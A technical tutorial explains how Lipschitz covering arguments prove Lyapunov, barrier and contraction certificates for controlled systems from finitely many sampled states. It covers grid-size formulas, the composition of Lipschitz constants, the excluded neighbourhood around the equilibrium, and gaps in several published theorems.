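# Lipschitz covering arguments: proving control certificates from finitely many samples

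## What does checking a certificate at sampled states leave unproved?

A Lipschitz covering argument proves that an inequality holds throughout a region by checking it at finitely many points. If the inequality holds at each point by some margin, and the quantity in it has a limited rate of change, then it also holds between the points, provided they are close enough together. Control engineers use the argument to verify certificates, which are functions that prove a controlled machine, such as a drone or a robot arm, is safe or stable. The argument matters most when the certificate is a neural network, because training normally tests a network only at sampled states.

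### States, controllers and certificates

The state x of a system is a list of n numbers that, together with the control input, determines the next state. The dynamics are the rule for computing that next state. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, and its input is the torque at the pivot. A controller chooses the input based on the state, so substituting the controller into the dynamics gives a closed loop, x_{t+1} = f(x_t), with no free input. Time is discrete here; in continuous time, derivatives replace next-step values.

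Safety and stability are claims about trajectories, the endless sequences x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on that start from infinitely many possible states. No finite number of simulations can cover them all. A certificate replaces the claim about trajectories with a condition on single states, as Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. They add that the word "certificate" does not imply that checking the condition takes little computation, as it would in complexity theory.

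A Lyapunov function certifies that a resting state is stable. It is a continuous function V that is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step within some region around the resting state. If f(x) is the state that follows x, this means V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region except the resting state. Engineers often think of V as a generalised energy. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) uses the discrete-time version of the theorem. If a set {V ≤ k} lies inside the region where V falls, a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the resting state.

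A barrier certificate concerns safety. Fix a set of initial states, a set of unsafe states and a bounded domain X that contains both. A function B is a barrier certificate if, for some number α between 0 and 1,

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state,
- B(f(x)) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x) at every state in X.

Safety follows by induction. A trajectory starts with B(x_0) ≤ 0. If B(x_t) ≤ 0 at some step, the third inequality gives B(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α)·B(x_t) ≤ 0, because 1 − α is not negative. So B never becomes positive along the trajectory. Every unsafe state has a positive B, so the trajectory never reaches one. The proof requires the trajectory to remain in X, where the third inequality holds, and this is guaranteed if f maps X into itself.

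For an example, let f(x) = x/2 on the box X = [−1, 1]^n, with B(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 and α = 1/2. In two dimensions B is at most zero on the unit disc and positive in the four corners of the square outside it, so the corners can serve as the unsafe set and a smaller disc as the initial set. Moving everything in the third inequality to one side gives

c(x) = B(f(x)) − B(x)/2 = (‖x‖²/4 − 1) − (‖x‖²/2 − 1/2) = −‖x‖²/4 − 1/2.

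This is at most −1/2, so c(x) ≤ 0 holds at every state. A certificate condition is an inequality of this form, required at every x in a domain. The barrier's other two inequalities and the Lyapunov decrease can also be written in this form, with a little care over strict inequalities and the resting state.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, use a version of the third inequality that lets the barrier rise by a fixed amount at each step but guarantees safety only for a limited number of steps. They also point out that failing to find a valid certificate does not show whether the system is safe.

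### How a network becomes a certificate

In the example a line of algebra settled the condition for all states at once. Most useful systems allow nothing so simple, and for a long time certificates took skill and luck to find. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey the approach that has spread since the late 2010s, which is to let a neural network play the part of B or V and to train it on its own violations. The engineer draws N states x_1, …, x_N from the domain and minimises

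(1/N) · Σ_j max(c(x_j), 0),

with one such term, suitably weighted, for each certificate condition. A state that satisfies the condition contributes nothing, and a state that breaks it contributes the size of the violation. Nobody has to label the data. Dawson and colleagues use 10,000 states for a pendulum and 100,000 for a satellite with six state variables. The second number sounds generous, but a grid of 100,000 points in six dimensions has fewer than seven points along each axis.

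Zero loss means that every sampled state satisfies the condition, but the certificate may still be invalid. Dawson and colleagues describe zero loss as statistical evidence only. An ideal loss would use the worst violation over the whole domain instead of the average over samples. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) define this loss in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* and note that reaching zero would prove the certificate valid. Computing it means solving a hard optimisation problem over the network at every training step, so they use samples instead. Their sampled loss is even weaker than the sampled loss above, because it averages c over the samples before discarding negative values. States that satisfy the condition by a wide margin can then cancel violations, so the loss can reach zero while some sampled states break the condition.

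A one-dimensional example shows how a certificate can fail between samples. Let X be the segment [−1, 1] and place 21 samples on it, 0.1 apart. Suppose c equals −0.5 everywhere except between the neighbouring samples 0.3 and 0.4, where it rises linearly to +0.1 at the midpoint and falls linearly back to −0.5. The training loss is zero, and every sample satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.5. Yet c is positive on an interval about 0.017 wide. The induction step of the safety proof fails at those states, so the proof no longer covers any trajectory that passes through them. The system may well be safe, but the certificate does not prove it. Checking more states at random is unreliable, since the bad interval fills 1/120 of the segment and a hundred independent uniform draws miss it about 43 percent of the time.

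Small violations of this sort occur in practice. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports that small counterexamples can remain near the edges of the certified region even after training that searches for counterexamples and learns from them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that a barrier trained with soft penalties need not be valid, and uses a monitor to track the barrier's value while the system runs.

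Some recent losses avoid this weakness, which comes from evaluating the network only at individual points. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) pass whole sets of states through the network, compute an outer bound on the outputs and penalise the worst value within that bound. Zero loss then proves that the certificate's conditions hold at every state in those sets. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a zero-loss theorem for monotone networks. A monotone function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so a single evaluation can check the whole box.

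### Distance, slack and soundness

Ruling out the bump requires a limit on how fast c can change. The function c is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |c(x) − c(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y in X. In one dimension, L bounds the steepness of the graph. The bump has to rise from −0.5 to zero within 0.05, half the gap between two samples, which takes a slope of at least 10. If L is known to be below 10, the bump is impossible.

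The covering radius τ of a set of samples is the largest distance from any state in X to its nearest sample. The 21 samples on the segment have τ = 0.05. A finite set of samples whose covering radius is at most ε is an ε-net. For a grid with spacing h that reaches the edges of an n-dimensional box, the states farthest from their nearest grid point are the cell centres, so τ = h√n/2 in Euclidean distance. Dawson and colleagues take τ to be h/2, which is correct on a line, or in higher dimensions if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

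Slack is the margin by which a condition holds, so c has slack s at x if c(x) ≤ −s. In the example f(x) = x/2, the slack is at least 1/2 at every state. The covering check requires a slack of Lτ at every sample.

A verifier is sound if every certificate it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid certificate. Soundness is easy to lose. In their pendulum experiment, Jin and colleagues set out to apply a covering check with 500 points in each set and a required slack of 0.0001. They apparently chose the slack by hand instead of computing it as the product of L and τ, since they found that values from 0.1 to 0.00001 made no difference to the functions they learned. The angle runs from −π to π and the angular velocity from −5 to 5, and 500 discs can cover this rectangle only if their radius is at least 0.2. A slack of 0.0001 is therefore enough only if L is at most 0.0005, which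 would mean that the condition varies by no more than about 0.006 over the entire rectangle. Unless the learned function is that flat, passing the check shows only that the condition holds at the sampled states.

### Three ways to deal with the gap

Dawson and colleagues divide verification methods into three groups, which differ in what an engineer learns from a positive result.

A statistical bound limits the violation probability, which is the probability that a fresh random state breaks the condition. The bound comes with a confidence, which is the probability over the draw of the samples that the bound is true. Such bounds are the easiest to obtain, but they allow some states to break the condition. In the picture above, the violation probability under uniform sampling is 1/120, so "at most 1 percent of states break the condition" is true even though the certificate is invalid. The share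 of trajectories that reach a violating state can also be much larger than 1 percent. Under f(x) = x/2 every trajectory moves towards the origin, so if the bump were there, all of them would end up inside it.

A Lipschitz covering argument checks whether any function that matches the observed values at the samples and changes no faster than L could exceed zero somewhere in X. If none could, the condition holds at every state, and this guarantee is deterministic when L and τ are known for certain. A failed check is inconclusive, because a valid certificate can fail when the samples are too sparse or L is too large.

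A solver uses the formulas of the network and the dynamics to check whether this particular c ever exceeds zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which searches for a counterexample and either finds one or proves the property by establishing that none exists. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a sound and complete solver for Lyapunov functions built from ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The counterexamples it finds go back into the training set.

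Dawson and colleagues name three drawbacks of the Lipschitz method. It assumes the worst possible variation between samples, and the Lipschitz constant may be hard to estimate or very loose. It needs a grid, whose size grows very quickly with the dimension of the state. It also does little to guide training, because engineers apply it only afterwards. The first two drawbacks are serious. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) supports the second, finding that the number of evenly spaced samples tends to be huge, and uses unevenly spaced ones instead. The third comes more from how engineers use the method than from the method itself, since a sample that fails the check could go back into training much as a counterexample does, though some of these samples would be false alarms.

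An advantage of a covering argument is that it needs only a trustworthy L and the values of c at states the engineer chooses, so it can also verify a certificate for a simulator that cannot be written as an equation. A solver needs a formula for f, or at least a reliable enclosure of it. Samari and colleagues, who survey systems whose dynamics are partly or wholly unknown, keep the statistical and Lipschitz groups but replace solvers with methods that exploit known structure, such as linearity or monotonicity.

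## How can finitely many checks prove an inequality everywhere?

Let c be the left-hand side of a certificate condition, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for c on the domain X. Place samples x_1, …, x_N in X with covering radius τ. The covering lemma is then:

If c(x_i) ≤ −Lτ at every sample, then c(x) ≤ 0 at every state x in X.

To prove it, take any state x in X. By the definition of the covering radius, some sample x_i lies within a distance τ of x. Between the two, c can rise by at most L times their distance, so

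c(x) ≤ c(x_i) + L·‖x − x_i‖ ≤ −Lτ + Lτ = 0.

The proof does not require c to be differentiable or the samples to form a regular pattern. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* notes that the samples may even lie outside X, as long as L is valid there too. Engineers usually find L by bounding the gradient of c, but a gradient bound limits the change in c only along paths inside the region where the bound holds. The straight line from a state to its nearest sample must therefore stay in that region, which it always does if the region is a box.

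The sides of the bump in the one-dimensional example have a slope of 12. With L = 12 and τ = 0.05, the lemma requires a slack of 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 at every sample. The 21 samples have a slack of only 0.5, so the check correctly rejects the certificate. If the engineer had wrongly taken L to be 10, the required slack would have been 0.5 and the invalid certificate would have passed.

If c(x_i) ≤ −Lτ − η at every sample, for some η > 0, the same argument gives c ≤ −η on all of X. The certificate then remains valid for the real system despite model error, provided the true c exceeds the modelled one by at most η at every state. Likewise, if c(x_i) < −Lτ at every sample, then c < 0 on all of X, as the Lyapunov decrease condition requires. The three conditions of a barrier certificate must be checked separately, each with its own L and with samples that cover the set where it applies.

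### How fine must the grid be?

The lemma establishes what a passed check proves. To plan a check, an engineer also needs to know when it is certain to pass. Let s be the true slack of the certificate, the largest number for which c ≤ −s on all of X. Every sample then satisfies c(x_i) ≤ −s, so the check passes whenever Lτ ≤ s.

For a box this gives a formula for the number of samples. Divide each side of [−R, R]^n into m equal parts, which cuts the box into m^n cells of width 2R/m, and put one sample at the centre of each cell. The states farthest from a centre are the corners of its cell. A corner differs from the centre by R/m in each of the n coordinates, so its distance is √n·R/m. Hence

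τ = R√n/m,

and the requirement Lτ ≤ s becomes

m ≥ R√n·L/s, with N = m^n samples in total.

The number of samples depends on L and s only through the ratio L/s, so multiplying the certificate by ten saves no samples, because it multiplies both L and s by ten. The exponent n is why the method needs so many samples in high dimensions.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, gives a different formula because his grid includes the edges of the box. With k points per axis, the spacing is 2R/(k − 1) and the covering radius is R√n/(k − 1), so k ≥ 1 + R√n·L/s is sufficient. This is one more point per axis than a cell-centred grid needs. All counts from here on are for cell-centred grids, except those from Preciado's experiments.

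### Four samples for the running example

In the running example with n = 2, the condition is c(x) = −‖x‖²/4 − 1/2 on the square [−1, 1]². Its largest value is −1/2, at the origin, so the true slack is 1/2. The gradient of c is −x/2, which has length ‖x‖/2. On the square this length is greatest at the corners, where ‖x‖ = √2, so the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is L = √2/2. The formula gives

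m ≥ 1·√2·(√2/2)/(1/2) = 2,

so four samples are enough. They are the centres of the four quarters of the square, (±1/2, ±1/2). Their covering radius is √2/2, and the required slack is Lτ = (√2/2)·(√2/2) = 1/2.

At the sample (1/2, 1/2), B = 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. The next state is (1/4, 1/4), where B = 1/8 − 1 = −7/8. Therefore c = −7/8 + 1/4 = −5/8, which is below the threshold of −1/2. The other three samples differ only in sign, and B depends only on squares, so they also give −5/8. All four samples pass, so the condition holds at every state of the square.

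Each sample has 1/8 more slack than it needs, so the check also proves that c ≤ −1/8 everywhere. Finer grids bring the proved margin closer to the true slack of 1/2:

| Cells per axis | Samples | Required slack Lτ | Largest sampled c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | inconclusive |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.625 | c ≤ −0.125 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | −0.531 | c ≤ −0.281 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | −0.505 | c ≤ −0.405 |
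| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.50005 | c ≤ −0.490 |

These figures use the exact L. A composition bound, which combines separate constants for B and f, is usually larger and so requires a finer grid.

The Lipschitz constant L and τ must be defined using the same distance. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the four samples have τ = 1/2 and L = 1. If it means the sum of the coordinate differences, τ = 1 and L = 1/2. The product is 1/2 in both cases, as it was for Euclidean distance. Combining the Euclidean L = √2/2 with τ = 1/2 from the largest-difference distance would give about 0.35, which is too little slack for the proof to work.

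The three products can differ when c changes at different rates along different axes. Preciado therefore also gives a bound that multiplies the largest partial derivative in each coordinate by half the cell width and adds the results. This bound is never larger than his Euclidean bound on cells of equal width, and for one of his certificates it lowered the required slack from 0.025 to 0.022.

### Why a valid certificate can fail the check

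The lemma shows that the covering check is sound, but the check is not complete. A small change to the running example illustrates both facts. Suppose the engineer requires a faster decrease, B(f(x)) ≤ B(x)/2 − a, with a ≥ 0. This adds a to c, so the true slack becomes 1/2 − a, while L and τ stay the same. The four sampled values become −5/8 + a, and they pass as long as a ≤ 1/8.

For a between 0 and 1/8, the check passes even though the true slack s is below Lτ = 1/2. The condition Lτ ≤ s is sufficient for a pass but not necessary, because the samples can miss the state where c is largest. For a above 1/8 and up to 1/2, the stricter condition still holds at every state, but the check fails on the four samples. For a above 1/2, the condition is false near the origin, and the check rejects it on any grid.

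A finer grid can prove many of the valid cases that a coarser one misses. At a = 1/4 the true slack is 1/4, the formula gives m = 4, and sixteen samples are enough. At a = 1/2 no cell-centred grid works, however fine. Here c(x) = −‖x‖²/4, so the true slack is zero. A grid with m cells per axis requires a slack of 1/m, but the samples nearest the origin have at most 1/(2m²), which is always smaller.

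A state with zero slack generally makes the check fail. If c(x*) = 0 at some state x*, the nearest sample x_i has c(x_i) ≥ −L·‖x* − x_i‖ ≥ −Lτ, so it can pass only if it lies exactly τ from x* and c falls at the full rate L all the way from x* to x_i. Every Lyapunov function has such a state, since f(x) = x at the resting state and so V(f(x)) − V(x) = 0 there. A covering argument for stability must therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the resting state and handle it by other means.

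When the slack is positive, some finite grid works. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* proves this for systems in continuous time. On a closed, bounded region that excludes the resting state, V decreases strictly everywhere if and only if some finite set of samples proves that it does. This is because a continuous function on such a region attains its maximum. If c is negative everywhere, its maximum is −s for some s > 0, and any samples with τ ≤ s/L will pass.

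The engineer rarely knows s beforehand, so they cannot tell from a rejection alone whether to refine the grid or discard the certificate. If c(x_i) > 0 at any sample, the certificate is invalid. A value between −Lτ and 0 is inconclusive, and the grid may be too coarse. Repeated refinement eventually proves any condition with positive slack and finds a counterexample to any false one, so it can run forever only when the slack is exactly zero.

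The test sometimes rejects a condition that the samples together can prove, because it uses one sample at a time and requires each to account for states a full distance τ away. Suppose the samples are at the two ends of the segment [0, 1], with c = −0.1 on the left, c = −0.9 on the right and L = 1. The covering radius τ is 0.5, so the left sample fails. But at distance t from the left end, the left sample implies c ≤ t − 0.1 and the right sample implies c ≤ 0.1 − t. One of these bounds is always zero or less, so the condition holds on the whole segment.

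### From Lyapunov's inequality to a grid oracle

Control engineers have used the argument to verify certificates for about a decade. In *A delta-sampling verification theorem for discrete-time, possibly discontinuous systems*, Bobiti and Lazar (2015) based the required slack on one continuity bound for the whole domain. Such a bound is hard to compute for a general nonlinear system, so in *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, Bobiti and Lazar (2016) computed the slack separately at each sample. For a smooth condition, this slack is the length of the gradient at the sample multiplied by the size of the surrounding cell, plus a bound on how much the curvature of c could contribute within that cell. They computed the second term with interval arithmetic, which uses ranges instead of single numbers.

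Local information can save many samples. In the running example, a single sample at the origin, with the whole square as its cell, proves the inequality that took four samples with a global Lipschitz constant. The gradient at the origin is zero. The second derivatives of c are −1/2 in each coordinate, so the curvature term is ½·(½ + ½) = 1/2. The sampled value is −1/2, so the check passes with equality.

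Bobiti and Lazar's algorithm starts with a rectangle that covers the domain and evaluates the condition at its centre. If the condition holds there with enough slack, the algorithm keeps the rectangle. Otherwise it splits the rectangle and repeats the test on each piece, down to a minimum size. The cells need not be cubes, which helps when the state variables have different ranges. On a two-dimensional example the method examined 2,012 samples, against 3,191 in the companion paper *A sampling approach to finding Lyapunov functions for nonlinear discrete-time systems*, which used cubes. Some cells still failed at the minimum size. In simulations started from those cells, most of the trajectories went to other resting states, so most of these rejections reflected the system's actual behaviour.

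The condition being checked is also easier to satisfy than a decrease at every step. It requires a simple function V, such as 10x_1² + x_2², to be smaller after M steps, with M = 4 in this example. The sum of V over the first M states of the trajectory is then a Lyapunov function in the usual sense.

Bobiti and Lazar exclude a neighbourhood of the resting state and handle it separately with a Lyapunov function for the linearised system. In the two-dimensional example, they use fmincon, a numerical optimiser in Matlab, to check that this function also works for the nonlinear system. The optimiser looks for a local optimum and cannot rule out a worse state elsewhere, so this part of the stability argument is weaker than the part based on samples.

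Their theorem also allows c to jump, as it can when a controller switches between modes, but its jump term can miss a jump inside a cell. The term is the size of the jump at the sample, which is zero whenever the sample lies off the switching surface, even if the surface cuts through the cell elsewhere. Suppose c is −1 to the left of zero and +1 from zero onwards, and a single sample at −0.1 represents the segment from −0.6 to 0.4. The slope, curvature and jump terms are all zero, so the sample passes although c is positive from 0 to 0.4. The proof works if the engineer aligns the cells with the switching surface, or adds the largest difference at the sample between any two modes that occur in the cell. The problem does not arise for continuous conditions, or in their switching example, where the surface runs along the edges of the cells once the first rectangle has been split.

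*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extends the covering argument to systems whose dynamics are still being learned. A statistical model gives an upper bound on V(f(x)). If this bound is below V(x) − Lτ at every grid point in the region, then V(f(x)) < V(x) throughout the region with a stated probability. The result is probabilistic because the model's bounds may be wrong, but the covering step is as certain as before.

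In *Meta-Learning-Based Adaptive Stability Certificates for Dynamical Systems* (2023), Jena, Kalathil and Xie use the continuous-time version for neural networks that adapt to changes in a system. They require the time derivative of V to be below zero by a margin of Lτ at the grid points. But they tune the size of this margin, and the proof holds only if the chosen value is at least Lτ. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) applies the argument to networks of interacting subsystems with time delays, using a separate grid for each subsystem.

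Preciado's 2026 paper states the guarantees and limits of the check most explicitly. It concerns contraction metrics, which measure distance so that neighbouring trajectories approach each other exponentially. A metric is valid if a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue at any state. Preciado takes c(x) to be the largest eigenvalue of this matrix at state x, so the condition becomes c(x) ≤ 0 at every state. The largest eigenvalue never changes by more than the matrix does, so a bound on how fast the matrix changes also gives a valid L.

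Preciado's grid oracle is a verifier that a training program can call repeatedly. It certifies the metric if c(x_i) ≤ −Lτ at every grid point and otherwise returns the points that fail. Preciado proves that the oracle is sound, that extra slack at the grid points gives a uniform margin, and that any metric with a true slack of at least Lτ passes. He also states that the oracle can reject valid metrics. He presents the underlying principle as established, citing later work by Bobiti and Lazar.

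In one of his experiments, the check used up more than half of the observed slack. The metric, built from polynomials on the square [−2, 2]², had L = 19.7. A grid with 2,001 points per axis, about four million in total, had a covering radius of 0.0014 and so needed a slack of 0.028 to cover the gaps between points. The smallest slack at any grid point was about 0.049, which left a proved margin of 0.022.

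The same experiments show that the check is incomplete, since a valid metric can fail it when the grid is too coarse. Preciado used a grid with 8,001 points per axis to certify 13 metrics built from small neural networks. Only one of the 13 passed on a grid with 2,001 points per axis.

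## Which constant does each certificate condition need?

In the running example, a line of calculus gave the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L for the covering check. When B is a neural network and f is a simulator, engineers usually have separate constants for B and f and must combine them in a way that depends on the condition.

### Conditions on the next state

Take the barrier condition c(x) = B(f(x)) − (1 − α)·B(x) and two states x and y. By the triangle inequality,

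|c(x) − c(y)| ≤ |B(f(x)) − B(f(y))| + (1 − α)·|B(x) − B(y)|.

The next states f(x) and f(y) are at most L_f·‖x − y‖ apart, so the first term is at most L_B·L_f·‖x − y‖. The second is at most (1 − α)·L_B·‖x − y‖. This gives the composition bound

L = L_B·L_f + (1 − α)·L_B.

Setting α = 0 gives the constant for the Lyapunov decrease condition, L_V·(L_f + 1). The conditions on the initial and unsafe sets involve only B, so their constant is L_B.

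L_f is the constant of the closed loop, in which a change of state also changes the input. Suppose the open-loop dynamics h(x, u) have constant L_h and the controller has constant L_π. If distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences, the pair of state and input moves at most 1 + L_π times as far as the state. This gives L_f ≤ L_h·(1 + L_π), the form Berkenkamp and colleagues use. For Euclidean distance, the factor 1 + L_π becomes √(1 + L_π²). A steeper controller therefore raises the required slack, and Berkenkamp and colleagues include that slack in the training objective to discourage steepness.

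In the running example with n = 2, L_f = 1/2, and L_B = 2√2 because the gradient of B is 2x. The composition bound is √2 + √2 = 2√2, four times the exact constant √2/2. The grid formula gives m ≥ √2·2√2/(1/2) = 8, so the check needs 64 samples instead of 4.

Part of the excess arises because L_B is the steepness of B at the corners of the square, while the next states all lie in [−1/2, 1/2]², where B is at most half as steep. Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice, in *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, use one constant for the certificate on the domain and another on the set of next states. Using two constants here lowers the bound to 3√2/2 and the grid to 36 samples. The rest of the excess arises because the triangle inequality ignores cancellation. It adds the rates of change of B(f(x)) and B(x)/2, but c is the difference between them, and both rise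 as x moves outwards.

If B has a Lipschitz gradient, with constant L_∇B, a different grouping keeps much of the cancellation. Let J_f be the matrix of partial derivatives of f and I the identity matrix. The gradient of c is J_fᵀ∇B(f(x)) − (1 − α)·∇B(x). Adding and subtracting (1 − α)·∇B(f(x)) gives the bound

L = (1 − α)·L_∇B·sup‖f(x) − x‖ + sup‖J_f − (1 − α)I‖·sup‖∇B‖,

where sup means the largest value over the domain, including the next states for ∇B. In the running example J_f = I/2, so the second term is zero. The first is ½·2·√2/2 = √2/2, the exact constant, and four samples are enough again.

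Regrouping helps most when the time step is short. A simulator that advances by a hundredth of a second barely moves the state, so V(f(x)) and V(x) nearly cancel. For f(x) = 0.99x and V(x) = ‖x‖² on the same square, the exact constant of V(f(x)) − V(x) is about 0.056. The regrouped bound is 0.057, while the composition bound is 5.6. Using the composition bound therefore requires about 100 times as many samples along each axis, or 10,000 times as many in two dimensions.

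When the next state is random, the certificate may need to decrease only on average. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, study neural controllers that observe the state with random noise. For any fixed value of the noise, the composition bound applies as before, and averaging over the noise cannot increase it, so they use L = L_B·(1 + L_h·(1 + L_π)). They cannot compute the average exactly for a network, so they divide the noise range into cells, use interval arithmetic to bound the average from above, and check the condition on that bound. If B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set and does not rise on average outside it, the system stays safe from x_0 with probability at least 1 − B(x_0).

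### Conditions on derivatives

In continuous time, f(x) is the velocity of the state, and the Lyapunov condition is ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. The quantity is a product, and both factors change with x. Its change between two states is

∇V(x)·f(x) − ∇V(y)·f(y) = (∇V(x) − ∇V(y))·f(x) + ∇V(y)·(f(x) − f(y)),

which gives

L = L_∇V·sup‖f‖ + sup‖∇V‖·L_f.

Montenegro and colleagues derive the same form for systems that mix continuous motion with jumps. A barrier condition that also contains a multiple of B, such as ∇B·f + γB ≤ 0, adds γ·L_B to the constant.

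The first term requires the gradient of V to be Lipschitz, which rules out a direct application to ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps at the edges of the pieces. The product ∇V·f can jump there too, so no finite L covers it. Smooth units such as tanh avoid the problem. In discrete time, the constant does not rule out a ReLU certificate, because the composition bound uses only values of B. Another weakness of ReLU units is that they output zero for every negative input, so a Lyapunov function V built from them may be zero at states other than the resting state.

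It is easy to use the discrete-time constant for a continuous-time condition by mistake. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026) do this in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, a study of railway power supplies. They require ∇V·f < −L_V·(1 + L_f)·h at every grid point, where h is the covering radius. This bound adds the pure number 1 to L_f, which is a rate per second in continuous time, and it ignores how the gradient of V changes between points. For f(x) = −10x and V(x) = ‖x‖² on the square [−1, 1]², the correct formula gives the true constant of ∇V·f, which is 40√2, or about 57, while L_V·(1 + L_f) gives about 31.

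Liu and colleagues also estimate L_f from the derivatives of f at the equilibrium alone, and L_V from the largest gradient at the grid points. Either estimate can be too low. They report certifying a five-substation system in 2,361 seconds, whereas a solver-based method failed after more than 13 hours. The times are not comparable, because Liu and colleagues' check does not prove stability.

The checked region includes the equilibrium, where ∇V·f = 0 and the condition has no slack. A strict check with a valid constant must fail near the equilibrium. If every grid point passes, as reported, the constant must be too small.

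### The hole around the equilibrium

A covering check of a Lyapunov decrease condition must exclude a neighborhood of the equilibrium, because the slack vanishes there. A smaller neighborhood requires a finer grid.

Let f(x) = x/2 and V(x) = ‖x‖² on the square. The decrease is c(x) = −¾‖x‖², which has Lipschitz constant L = 3√2/2, or about 2.1. A sample at distance r from the origin has slack ¾r², so it passes only if τ is at most about 0.35r², which is 0.0035 at r = 0.1 and 0.000035 at r = 0.01. The grid needs 100 cells per axis, or 10,000 samples, for every sample at least 0.2 from the origin to pass. It needs 160,000 samples to reduce that distance to 0.1, and 2.56 million to reduce it to 0.05. In two dimensions, each halving of the distance multiplies the number of samples by 16.

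A local Lipschitz constant helps because c is also flatter near the origin. If the slope is bounded separately in each sample's neighbourhood, a sample at distance r from the origin can cover a radius of about 0.37r, so an adaptive grid can use cells whose size is proportional to r. But the cell size still goes to zero at the origin, so no finite number of cells can cover the region all the way to it.

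One option is to remove a ball of radius μ around the equilibrium and prove the decrease only outside it. This gives practical stability, meaning that trajectories eventually stay near the equilibrium but need not converge to it. Montenegro and colleagues prove a general result which implies that, if a‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ b‖x‖², trajectories starting in a suitable level set inside the domain stay within μ·√(b/a) of the equilibrium after a finite time. This bound can exceed μ because the level sets of V may be elongated. For V(x) = 10x_1² + x_2², it is about 3.2μ.

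Their proof works for continuous motion but has a gap when the state jumps. It applies the decrease condition to every jump, including jumps that start inside the removed ball, where the condition may fail. A system could therefore enter the ball and then jump far from the equilibrium. Since f(0) = 0 and f has Lipschitz constant L_f, a jump from inside the ball of radius μ lands within L_f·μ of the equilibrium. The corrected radius is μ·max(1, L_f)·√(b/a), provided that the corresponding level set lies inside the domain.

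To prove convergence to the equilibrium itself, the engineer needs a separate argument inside the ball. Near the equilibrium a smooth f is almost linear: f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is a matrix and ‖g(x)‖ ≤ κ‖x‖² for some number κ. If the linear part is stable, there is a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx that falls by xᵀQx at each step of the linear system, with P and Q positive definite. For the full system it still falls at distance r whenever

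λ_min(Q) > 2‖AᵀP‖·κ·r + ‖P‖·κ²·r²,

where λ_min(Q) is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. For f(x) = x/2 + x² on a line, with P = 1, the values are Q = 3/4 and κ = 1, and the condition holds for r below 1/2. This is a proof for every state in the interval and uses no samples.

The covering argument shows that each trajectory it covers enters a small region around the equilibrium. That region must fit inside a level set on which the quadratic function is known to decrease, so that these trajectories then converge. A larger κ requires a smaller μ, and therefore a finer grid outside the ball.

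### Separate covers for the initial and unsafe sets

A barrier certificate must also satisfy B ≤ 0 on the initial set and B > 0 on the unsafe set. In the running example, the initial set is the disc of radius 1/2 around the origin, and the unsafe set consists of four squares in the corners, [0.8, 1]² and its mirror images.

One sample at the origin covers the disc with τ = 1/2. On the disc L_B = 1, so the required slack is 1/2, and B(0) = −1 satisfies this. One sample at the centre of each corner square has τ = 0.1√2. With L_B = 2√2, B must exceed 0.4 there, and it is 0.62. These five samples, together with the four for the decrease condition, prove all three inequalities. With the composition bound, the total is 69 samples.

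If the engineer reuses the grid for X and keeps only the points inside each set, those points may not cover the set. For example, the four-point grid at (±1/2, ±1/2) has no points inside the initial disc, so a check on the points inside would pass without testing anything. Even on a fine grid, a state near the edge of a set may have its nearest grid point outside the set. The engineer can fix this by also checking every grid point within τ of the set, provided that L is valid there.

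Two published theorems don't account for states whose nearest grid point lies outside the region where the condition must hold. Berkenkamp and colleagues want the decrease to hold throughout a level set {V ≤ k}, but their theorem requires checking only the grid points inside it. Checking all grid points with V ≤ k + L_V·τ would close the gap, because V can rise by at most L_V·τ between a state and its nearest grid point. Zhi and colleagues need the average decrease at every state outside the unsafe set, but they also check only the grid points outside it. They avoid the problem for the initial and unsafe sets by using interval arithmetic to bound B over each whole set.

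### Next states outside the domain

The safety proof requires every next state f(x) to lie in X. Many theorems assume this. Berkenkamp et al. and Zhi et al. define the dynamics as a map from the domain into itself, and Montenegro et al. require all jumps to end inside the domain. The assumption may be false for a real machine when X is a box chosen by the engineer.

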